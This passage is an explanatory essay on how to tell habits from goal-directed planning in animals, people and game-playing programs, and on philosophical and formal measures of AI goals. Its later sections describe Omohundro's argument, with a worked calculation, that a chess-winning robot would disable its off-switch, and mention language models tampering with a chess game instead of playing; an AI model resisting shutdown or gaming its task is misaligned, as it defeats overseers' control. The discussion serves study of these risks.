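The theory also explains two exceptions. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training, because their experience is spread over more possibilities and their cached values remain uncertain. Entering the food tray also tends to remain sensitive for longer than pressing the lever, although Daw and colleagues consider the evidence for this less persuasive. The tray is only one step from the food, so tree search adds less error. Their simulations reproduced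 the overall pattern, but they did not try to match the exact rates at which rats press.

Daw and colleagues also consider a system that searches part of the way and uses cached values for the rest. A rat using this system would adapt to a devalued food only if its search reached the food, just as the stone-game program adapts only if its search reaches finished games.

### Habits are harder to produce in people

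Some early studies with people agreed with the animal results. Dolan and Dayan describe one in which people with little training stopped choosing a food after eating their fill of it, and another in which people with long training kept responding for a food they no longer wanted.

Later results are less consistent. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely, then made it less likely. Some participants trained for three days before the change and others for less. Like the mice, participants learned about the change during the test. Both groups then pressed less, but unlike with the mice, longer training made no detectable difference to how much they cut back.

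*The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026) proposes a different measure, the delay when people have to replace a practised response under time pressure. Its results suggest that practice makes responses harder to replace. But the choice of measure matters, because *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) found that a devaluation task and a task with new responses gave different results under time pressure. Both tasks allowed only two responses, so it is hard to tell a habit from a random error.

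Devaluation may also be too weak. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) that researchers can then mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Someone who has just eaten a lot of chocolate may still want a little more, so they could reasonably keep working for it.

In *Motivational control of habits*, Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025) used a stronger form of devaluation. Their 41 participants learned which symbols went with which fictional currencies, and which keys earned those currencies. Seeing a symbol then made them press the key for its currency more often, even though they had never practised that key with the symbol present. Many researchers treat this effect as a habit that doesn't depend on the outcome's value. But when Eder and colleagues made one currency worthless, its symbol no longer had the effect.

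Eder and colleagues suggest that people can override such responses when they have enough reason to. In an earlier experiment, spoiling the taste of lemonade removed the effect only if participants had to drink the lemonade immediately afterwards. However, the brain scans in the 2025 study do not support the proposed mechanism. The researchers expected more activity in a region involved in controlling responses but found less.

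### Is goal-directed behaviour the same as model-based behaviour?

Daw and colleagues identify goal-directed behaviour with tree search and habits with cached values. There are several reasons to doubt this.

Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that failing a devaluation test does not prove that an animal acts from habit. The animal may be confused, may have forgotten what the lever does, or may not connect what the lever does with what it currently wants. Similarly, the stone-game program with a two-ply search plans, but makes the wrong move because it relies on its old values.

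Many studies of people use a game with two choices in a row instead of devaluation. The player first chooses option A or option B. Option A leads to one pair of symbols 70% of the time and to a second pair 30% of the time, and option B has the reverse odds. The player then picks a symbol from that pair, and the pick may earn them money.

Suppose a player picks A, unexpectedly gets the second pair, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again because A led to a reward, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to pick B because B is the usual route to the second pair. Most people's choices are a mixture of the two.

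In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014) gave 18 men both this game and a devaluation test to check whether the two measure the same thing. Men who made more model-based choices in the game also tended to respond more to devaluation. But after exclusions, the comparison covered at most 14 men, which is too few to settle the question. Balleine and Dezfouli add that researchers assume participants understand the game as its designers do, but participants may represent its structure quite differently.

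Brain scans provide some evidence that people use both kinds of value. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which people chose a route through a three-step tree. A computer made the middle choice by minimax, so people had to work out what it would do to choose well. Activity in one brain region, the caudate, followed the values of different branches of the tree, while activity in another, the putamen, followed the values of choices that people had practised many times. But another study found signs of model-based values in parts of the putamen too, so the two systems may not be neatly separated in the brain.

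### Stored predictions without search

A player can also pass a devaluation test without searching or storing a single fixed value for each action. It can store predictions of what will happen and combine them with whatever it currently wants. The standard version of this is the *successor representation*, which stores the expected number of future visits M(s,x) to every state x, starting from s and following the current policy. Later visits usually count for less. The value of s is then

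V(s) = Σ M(s,x) r(x)

where r(x) is the present worth of state x. If r changes, the new values follow from one sum, with no search. For example, a rat might store only the prediction that pressing a lever leads to food. If the food becomes worthless, so does pressing, and the rat stops. But if the lever no longer delivers food, the prediction is wrong until the rat learns a new one.

In the stone game, a player could store who will take the last stone after each move if both sides play perfectly for the original goal. From six stones, the stored predictions are:

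- after removing two, the player takes the last stone;
- after removing one or three, the opponent does.

If taking the last stone now loses, the player stops removing two and rates the other moves equally. Removing one wins, but removing three loses, because the opponent can take two and leave a single stone. The stored predictions don't account for this reply because they are based on an opponent who tries to take the last stone.

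| Player | From six, if the last stone loses | From five, with at most two stones per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Full minimax search | removes 1 (correct) | removes 2 (correct) |
| Stored policy | removes 2 | removes 1 |
| One-ply search with old values | removes 2 | removes 1 |
| Stored predictions | removes 1 or 3 | removes 1 |

A devaluation test usually checks only whether the old behaviour becomes less frequent. The player with stored predictions would pass because it no longer removes two stones, even though it finds the right move only half the time. To show that a player plans, a test should require it to find a new action that serves the new goal, and also include changes to the rules.

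### Policies that take the goal as an input

Researchers call a policy *goal-conditioned* if its input includes the goal. A goal-conditioned table for the stone game could have one column for taking the last stone and another for avoiding it. For six stones, the first column would list removing two and the second removing one. A player with this table passes the changed-goal test without any search. The table doesn't give moves for a goal it leaves out, such as taking an even number of stones over the whole game.

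It is easy to store the answers for two goals. But a policy that succeeds at a large variety of goals has to reflect a great deal about what actions lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that under certain conditions, such a policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- *The environment* has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P of reaching a given state after a given action doesn't change over time, and every state can eventually lead to every other.
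- *The goals* are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
- *The agent* receives the full state and the goal, and always chooses the same action given the same history and goal. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

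From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and an agent with no avoidable failures (δ = 0), the maximum error is √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9), the maximum error rises to about 0.32. It falls back to 0.1 if the agent achieves the same fraction for goals of depth 501.

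The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error can be almost 0.02, or nearly twice the probability. An agent can therefore do well at these goals without learning much about unlikely consequences.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof works by making the agent choose between two bets. Suppose a lever delivers food with a probability that we want to find out. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

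- start by ringing a bell, then get food from at most *k* of the next 20 presses;
- start by switching on a light, then get food from more than *k* of them.

The agent's first action shows which bet it has chosen. If the true probability is 0.35, the chance of getting food more than six times is 58%, so a perfect agent switches on the light when *k* = 6. The chance of getting food at most seven times is 60%, so it rings the bell when *k* = 7. We try different values of *k*, see that the agent's choice changes at seven, and estimate the probability as 7/20, or 0.35.

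Each press adds two subgoals (pressing the lever, then getting or missing the food), and the first action adds one more, so the earlier example with depth 51 corresponds to 25 presses. The maximum error of 0.1 equals the standard deviation of the share of heads in 25 tosses of a fair coin.

The proof only requires the agent to succeed at the small set of goals used as bets. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. A similar method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

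Richens and colleagues also prove that the result doesn't extend to *myopic* agents, which only have to achieve goals on the next step. Suppose one lever delivers food with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. A myopic agent that wants food picks the first, but it would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Its choices therefore show which lever is better, but not how likely either is to deliver food. Goals with many steps make it possible to compare a probability with a range of bets.

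### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to pick between the two bets always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and nothing can be learned from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the maximum error rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

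Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals can reveal the model of an agent that does not choose at random. Choices between just two sequences of subgoals are enough, and the error even shrinks faster as the sequences get longer.

His most surprising extension covers environments in which the agent can't observe the full state. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the agent can achieve the goals in the proof by moving at random after its first action. It only has to know which bet is more likely to succeed, and it can win without finding out that it has won.

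That result holds for goals that refer to the true states and have no penalty for taking a long time. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could do perfectly without any information about the true probabilities. Cifuentes also notes that a time penalty might make the result false.

### A policy with only one goal

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". Their claim is about the information a policy contains. An enormous table with an entry for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem, and we could calculate a model from it, but a player using the table would only look up moves. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show whether an agent uses the model to plan.

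The theorem also doesn't cover a policy trained for a single goal, such as winning at chess. The stone game shows why one goal can be too few to reveal the rules. Suppose players may take five stones at once as well as one, two or three. The losing piles are still the multiples of four, because taking five from one of them never leaves a multiple of four. The original policy therefore remains perfect, and nobody could tell from its moves whether taking five is legal. If the policy also accepted the goal of winning as quickly as possible, its move from five stones would show whether taking five is legal, because it would take all five if it could and one otherwise.

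Chess fits the other assumptions only with some adjustments. Pawns can't move backwards, so most positions can't lead back to earlier ones unless the environment includes starting a new game. The opponent also becomes part of the environment and must choose replies with fixed probabilities. Any model we recovered would then describe that opponent's habits as well as the rules of chess.

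## Does planning show that a program pursues a goal?

A minimax program that searches to the end of the stone game adapts at once when its programmer changes what counts as winning, while a player with stored moves keeps playing for the old goal. This contrast is the main reason people treat planning as a sign of a goal. The argument has four steps:

1. A planner represents possible outcomes and how good each of them is.
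2. It chooses an action because of the outcome that it predicts.
3. Its actions therefore change to suit a new goal or a change in the world.
4. Pursuing a goal consists in choosing actions that depend in this way on outcomes and their worth.

Steps 1 and 2 fit minimax closely. Step 3 holds only within the depth of the search, because a shallow search that uses old learned values still plays for the old goal. Step 4 is a claim about what "pursuing a goal" means, and there are several competing claims.

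Even if every planner pursues a goal, a program that doesn't plan might pursue one too, so a lack of planning doesn't show that a program has no goal.

### Predicting a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defines goals by what they help an observer to predict. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move:

- From the *physical stance*, we trace what happens in its circuits. This would work in principle but take far too long.
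- From the *design stance*, we follow the instructions in its program and assume that nothing breaks down.
- From the *intentional stance*, we assume that it has certain information and wants to win, and we work out the most rational move.

Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent would do better to look for the strongest move and expect the computer to play it. He called anything we can predict this way an *intentional system*.

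Daniel Dennett thinks it is a mistake to worry about whether the computer "really" has beliefs and desires, because our predictions are the same whatever we call the states we attribute to it. The choice of stance is practical, so the same person can use the intentional stance to play against a computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

Planning matters in this account only because it helps a program find good moves. A program that found the same moves without planning would be just as predictable, and so just as much an intentional system.

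The account works less well for programs that play badly. A program with a two-ply search may give up two pawns to delay the loss of a knight it can't save. An opponent who expects the most rational move won't predict these sacrifices.

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, raises the same problem for people. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich the wrong change, Stich assumes that the boy is still bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. We often explain people's behaviour by their mistakes, but an ideally rational system doesn't make any.

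One solution is to assume a less than ideal player. If we suppose that the chess program wants to keep its pieces but sees only two plies ahead, we can predict that it will give up the pawns. The model of human players in four in a row similarly assumes limited search and lapses of attention. Dennett doubted this solution and compared it to adding a rule to chess that a game is still legal if it contains no more than *k* illegal moves.

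The solution works well for chess programs, but it makes the intentional stance more dependent on the design stance. To predict the mistake, we need to know how deep the program searches, which is a fact about its design.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They measure how much better we can predict a player's choices if we assume that it has a particular goal than if we guess at random. For a single choice, the calculation works as follows:

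1. Give each outcome a number that fits the supposed goal, such as +1 for winning and −1 for losing.
2. Build a model player that is as random as possible for its level of success. It gives each move a probability proportional to e^(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the expected outcome of the move and β sets how strongly the model favours good moves.
3. Choose the β that best predicts the real player's moves.
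4. Average the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to those moves, and subtract the same average for random guessing.

In their example, a mouse has cheese either on its left or on its right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is ln 2, which makes the model go towards the cheese equally often. The average logarithm is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

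A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

Suppose a player in the stone game must move with five stones left, where only removing one stone wins, and both sides play perfectly afterwards. A player who always removes one stone scores ln 3, or about 1.10. A player who removes one stone 80% of the time, two stones 10% of the time and three stones 10% of the time scores 0.46.

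From four stones, every move loses, so the model player has no reason to favour any of them. Every real player, including a minimax program, therefore scores 0. A low score may only mean that the position gives a player no chance to reveal its goal. MacDermott and colleagues interpret their measure as the amount of evidence for a goal.

They also tested it in a small grid world, where a player must reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal to cover more squares, the best player's score fell, because more ways of moving would have reached the goal. For the same reason, beating a very weak opponent is poor evidence that a chess program is trying to win.

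### How much of its ability a player uses

A strong player usually has a more predictable effect on the result than a weak one, so this score partly measures skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

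where each result is an average. Suppose random play wins 20% of games, and a player could win them all by making full use of its ability but wins only 60%. Its goal-directedness is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.5. If another player also wins 60% but can't do any better, it scores 1.

The hard part is finding out what a player could do. Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks with several parts, then tested each part separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly different heights each time. They first checked how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task, then used this to calculate how tall its towers should have been.

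All the models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, took fewer measurements when the task included the towers. In a harder version, one model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling a model to try hard improved its results somewhat, but it still performed below its ability.

A low score doesn't mean that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in their instructions. Training may also have taught them to keep answers short or to finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measurement. The test also assumes that a model can combine the parts of the task. A model that can't may score low even if it is pursuing the goal.

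### Search for an explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an *optimiser* by its internal workings, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching and the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

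The table shows how all four accounts apply to the choice of move when five stones remain. The lookup table lists the moves that the minimax program would make. The policy network is the player that removes one stone 80% of the time.

| Player | Intentional system? | Predictability score | Share of ability used | Optimiser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax program | yes | 1.10 | 1 | yes |
| Lookup table with the same moves | yes | 1.10 | 1 | no |
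| Policy network | mostly | 0.46 | 0.7 or 1 | depends on its internal workings |
| Random mover | no | 0 | 0 or undefined | no |

The policy network has two possible scores in the fourth column because it is unclear how well it could play. If we let it always play its most probable move, it would win every time, so it uses (80 − 33)/(100 − 33), or about 0.7, of its ability. If we count its random choice as part of its design, it already plays as well as it can and scores 1. The random mover scores 0 if it could play better; otherwise, the formula divides zero by zero.

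Only the definition of an optimiser distinguishes the minimax program from the lookup table, but that definition is hard to apply to trained networks. So far there is only partial evidence that Leela's network compares lines of play. The Sokoban network does choose between routes, but apparently without explicitly scoring them, so it is unclear whether it is an optimiser.

### A lookup table that plays perfectly

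The philosopher Ned Block used a similar table to argue that behaviour alone can't show intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Whatever someone types, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and outputs the next line. It could converse as well as a person, but Block thought it clearly had no intelligence of its own.

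The same objection applies to goals. If a lookup table makes every move that a minimax program would make, an account based only on those moves has to treat the two alike. Dennett accepts this kind of result. Stich describes Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely resemble Mary's, while Sally's program calculates the same responses quite differently. Mary's beliefs and desires predict both robots' actions equally well, so the intentional stance doesn't distinguish them.

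According to the four-step argument, the table fails at step 3 because it keeps its old moves when the goal changes. But a table with a column for each goal passes that test, and adding columns for a different limit on stones per turn lets it handle that rule change too. The player still only looks up entries and never predicts anything.

Making the table doesn't require planning either. Endgame tablebases do result from a minimax calculation, and each entry is there because of where the move leads, so one might say that whoever made them planned. But a program could instead fill in the table by the Q-learning rule, playing random games until it learned which moves win, without a model of the game to predict the consequences of a move.

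Planning is therefore not necessary for behaviour that suits a goal, even when the goal changes. Whether it is necessary for *pursuing* a goal depends on how we read step 4. The larger table pursues a goal if only the pattern of behaviour counts, but not if the player itself has to predict outcomes and choose between them.

The second reading better fits how we normally explain actions. When we say that someone took an umbrella to stay dry, we mean that this aim caused them to take it. Stich similarly argues against Dennett that beliefs and desires are internal states that cause behaviour, so we could be wrong about whether a person has them, however well they help us predict what the person does.

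In practice, the objection is weaker than it seems. Shannon's dictionary of chess moves would be far too large to build even for a single goal, and each new goal or rule would need its own entries. If a player copes with many goals and rules that nobody prepared it for, planning is a much better explanation than a list of answers. But the player could also be combining stored predictions with each new goal instead of planning.

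### Goals from outside

Another objection is that a minimax program can't have a goal of its own because its programmer chose the outcome values. If the programmer reversed the signs of those values, the same program would play to lose.

This proves less than it seems to, because nobody chooses all their own desires, and a person's hunger is just as real even though it evolved. Dennett explicitly sets aside a system's origin when he treats a chess computer as an intentional system. The four-step argument also depends only on how the program uses its objective, not on where the objective came from.

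Control from outside raises a harder problem than an outside origin. Dennett concedes that we would change our minds about some "people" if we discovered they were puppets that Martians controlled remotely. Stich asks why the discovery should matter on Dennett's account, since we could still predict the puppets by treating them as rational.

Suppose a chess website has an account that only passes on the moves of a human grandmaster. We could predict those moves very well by assuming that the account wants to win. But the grandmaster predicts the outcomes and chooses the moves, so the goal belongs to the grandmaster. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument give the right answer here because they depend on where the prediction and the choice take place. They also distinguish the account from a minimax program, which chooses its own moves once the programmer has set the outcome values.

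A program can also plan without pursuing a lasting goal. People often use Stockfish to analyse finished games. In each position, it searches for the best move for the side whose turn it is. That objective doesn't carry over to the next calculation, so Stockfish isn't trying to make either White or Black win the game.

Planning also doesn't guarantee that the objective makes sense. A program could search six plies with an evaluation function that returns random numbers. The program would be an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but an observer who didn't know the numbers would find it hard to tell what goal it was pursuing.

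Planning therefore shows that a program has a goal only in a limited sense. While a minimax program is choosing a move, it has an objective that explains its choice. This doesn't mean it keeps the same objective over time, can reconsider it or minds whether it succeeds. People who say that Stockfish "wants" to win may have any of these further claims in mind, and its search isn't evidence for them.

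### Winning or a high estimate

Even within a single search, it is unclear whether the objective is to win or to reach a position with a high estimate. To tell the two objectives apart, we need positions where they favour different moves.

Suppose White can either capture a queen or begin a forced checkmate that takes five plies. A program that searches two plies and scores unfinished games only by material will capture the queen, because that gives the higher material count. If the same program searches five plies, it will choose the checkmate, because it scores finished games by their result and this one is a win. As a search gets deeper, more of the values come from finished games, and winning becomes a better description of the goal.

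Go provides a similar test between two possible goals, winning and scoring as many points as possible. Players score points for territory, and the player with more points wins. Programs based on Monte Carlo tree search often give up points when they are ahead if this makes the win safer. They assign the same value to a win by half a point as to a win by fifty, so it would be wrong to say that they are trying to maximize their score.

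How a program's value function is trained also matters. AlphaZero's training corrects its values when they fail to predict who wins, whereas Shannon's program had no way to correct its weights. It is therefore reasonable to say that AlphaZero's training aims at winning, even when its network makes a mistake.

But nothing corrects the network during a game. When an opponent surrounds KataGo's ring of stones, KataGo still rates the group as safe and doesn't defend it, because its moves depend on its estimate of the position. The aim of winning explains why training gave the estimate its values, but not why KataGo leaves the group undefended. "The goal of the program" can therefore mean either a high estimate or a win.

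The predictability measure can't settle this by itself. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a player's choices affect a final result only through some intermediate states, the player scores at least as high for controlling the intermediate states as for controlling the result. This assumes that we consider every possible way of valuing them.

In chess, if both players choose each later move based only on the current position, a move affects the result only through the position it creates. A program that scores highly for winning must therefore score at least as highly for creating certain positions. Its moves alone don't reveal whether it values winning or creating those positions for its own sake.

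### How much of the world the goal covers

A chess program can choose a move because of a particular consequence only if its model includes that consequence. Stockfish's model contains positions and legal moves, but not the computer, the opponent or the power switch. Stockfish therefore can't choose a move to prevent someone from switching it off, even though it would lose the game if they did.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a robot with the goal of winning at chess would, unless its designers took special care, resist being switched off, copy itself and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot wouldn't need to value these things for themselves, because it can't win if it is switched off, and more computing power would help it play better.

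Suppose such a robot scores +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and wins 90% of the games it finishes and loses the rest, for an average of +0.8. There is a 25% chance that someone will switch it off before the game ends, and an unfinished game counts as 0. If it plays on, its expected score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. If it disables the switch first, its expected score is 0.8.

Like a minimax program, the robot chooses the action with the best expected result. This rule can lead it to disable the switch only if its model includes the switch and its list of actions includes disabling it. Otherwise, the rule only produces chess moves. The robot would also have no reason to disable the switch if its objective counted an unfinished game as 0.8.

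Omohundro's argument therefore applies to a planner with a broad model of the world and many possible actions, but not to an ordinary chess program, however strong. A stronger search finds better moves on the board without adding anything else to the model. Language models have a wider range of actions, and some that were supposed to win at chess have tampered with the game instead of playing it.

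An observer who looks only at behaviour can easily get the scope of a goal wrong. Suppose a chess program always plays against a man who gets angry when he loses. Its moves are equally good for winning and for annoying him, so the predictability measure gives both goals the same score.

To tell whether the program aims to win or to annoy its opponent, we could replace the opponent with someone who enjoys losing. The program would still play to win, even though winning no longer annoyed anyone. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changes like this might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour only in familiar circumstances, but they leave the method to future work. Here we can answer more quickly if we know what the program represents, because a program that represents only the board can't be trying to annoy people.

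### Direct and amortised optimisation

Whether a program searches may matter for safety even if it doesn't settle what counts as a goal. Beren Millidge argues this in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture. A *direct* optimiser, such as a tree search, calculates the best response to each situation as it arises. An *amortised* optimiser learns in advance to produce good responses, then uses what it has learned.

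One reader found the post's equations confusing and suggested a simpler version. For games, it comes to:

- direct: play the move *a* with the highest value U(s,a), calculated for the current position s;
- amortised: play f(s, φ), where training has already chosen the parameters φ that give the lowest average error on its data.

Millidge expects amortised systems to be safer than direct optimisers. A direct optimiser with enough computing power can suddenly behave quite differently, because it may find a strategy nobody has used. A chess program based on tree search can find one from the rules alone. An amortised system must learn from millions of games, and its behaviour in new situations should stay close to what it learned.

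More computing power should also affect the two kinds of system differently. It lets a direct optimiser get closer to the best possible score on its objective, so any mistake in the objective becomes more serious. An amortised system instead matches the patterns in its training data more closely. Millidge argues that better training could make such a system safer if those patterns include little dangerous behaviour. Developers can also choose the data, whereas with a purely direct optimiser they can only try to get the objective right.

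Direct optimisation makes it easier both to introduce a bad goal and to remove one, as the stone game shows. If a programmer accidentally reverses the value of an empty pile, a minimax program starts playing to lose on its next move, while a policy that has finished training isn't affected. Correcting the mistake would also change the minimax program's play immediately, whereas a policy trained with the wrong value would need more training.

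Readers of the Conjecture post raised several objections, including that the argument depends on where the data comes from. Developers can use extra computing power to generate more data, and a system that explores widely will find the same unwanted strategies as a direct optimiser. Removing them from the data could be as hard as preventing a search from finding them. Game programs support this objection, since AlphaZero's policy learns from its own tree search, and the ChessBench networks learned from Stockfish's.

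Another objection was that we know little about how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations. They may become less competent, as chess networks do in unusual positions, but they may also pursue the wrong goal competently. We can measure how errors on familiar data fall as systems get larger, but errors on unfamiliar data are much harder to predict because we can't list all the situations that might arise.

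Readers also doubted that direct and amortised optimisers would remain separate. Millidge accepts that training could produce a direct optimiser inside an amortised one, but thinks this is difficult in networks that do a fixed amount of calculation without repetition. One reader replied that nobody knows what kinds of network a direct optimiser requires. The Sokoban network now provides a small example of learned planning, although its layers run repeatedly. People can also add a search program to a trained network, as AlphaZero's developers did, or let a language model write out its plans.

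Millidge expects advanced AI to be a hybrid that relies mainly on amortised optimisation, much as people rely on habit for familiar tasks and plan for difficult new ones. If so, the distinction is more useful for describing parts of a system than for sorting whole systems into safe and dangerous. An amortised policy that proposes only familiar actions could make a search safer, but a powerful search could still find harmful uses for those actions.

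### Is there a fact of the matter?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a measurement shows only how well a system fits the observer's way of modelling it.

They argue that we can describe a goal in more or less detail. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The different descriptions may predict the same behaviour, and it isn't obvious which one a measurement is about.

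Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases in which behaviour can't reveal a goal. In one, every direction leads the mouse into a black hole, so a mouse that wanted to reach the black hole would behave like one that moved at random. This resembles the pile of four stones, where every move loses. The predictability score is 0 in both cases, but they point out that in such a case 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get.

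Examining a system's internal workings raises other problems. Different systems may pursue the same goal in completely different ways, so what we learn from one may not help with another. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese, even though nothing inside it represents cheese specifically.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether they could read a goal from a network's parameters. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to identify the task from the parameters, but these classifiers did no better than chance. The experiment is weak evidence that goals can't be read from networks in general, since another method might have worked. Researchers have read planned routes from the activations of Sokoban networks and changed the routes by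 editing those activations. But a route is a means to a goal, so this only partly answers the objection.

The best reply is that a measurement can depend on a point of view and still be objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres per hour relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Similarly, anyone who uses the same actions, outcomes and environment should get the same predictability score for a player.

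Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, defends a similar position. He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" that we can detect only by adopting the intentional stance and checking how well it predicts behaviour. By comparison, he says, if astrologers could reliably predict some people's behaviour, those people would be "astrological systems", but as far as we know there aren't any. Whether a method of prediction works is a fact about the world, even though someone has to choose the method.

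This reply may seem to attribute goals to too many things, since Dennett says that the intentional stance works on a thermostat and, to some extent, even on lightning, which "wants" to find the best way to the ground. But a goal adds little to our understanding of a thermostat, because we can predict it just as well from a rule about when it switches off the boiler. Assuming that a strong chess program is trying to win helps us predict its moves in a vast number of positions, even though we could never follow its calculations by hand.

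More tests can reduce the number of possible descriptions of a player's goal. Some Go programs give up points for a safer win, which rules out the goal of winning by the largest margin. Seeing how a player responds when the rules or the value of an outcome change can rule out other descriptions. If two descriptions agree about what a player would do in every possible test and about how it chooses its actions, it is hard to see what would make one right and the other wrong.

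Rajcic and Søgaard also object that most measures treat a player as if it were alone. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do, and so on. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this soon makes the calculation impossible.

Two-player games like chess are a favourable exception because the minimax value defines a good move without requiring us to work out what each player believes about the other. Few situations outside games are so simple. When there are many players with partly shared interests, there may be no single standard of good play against which to compare a player's choices.
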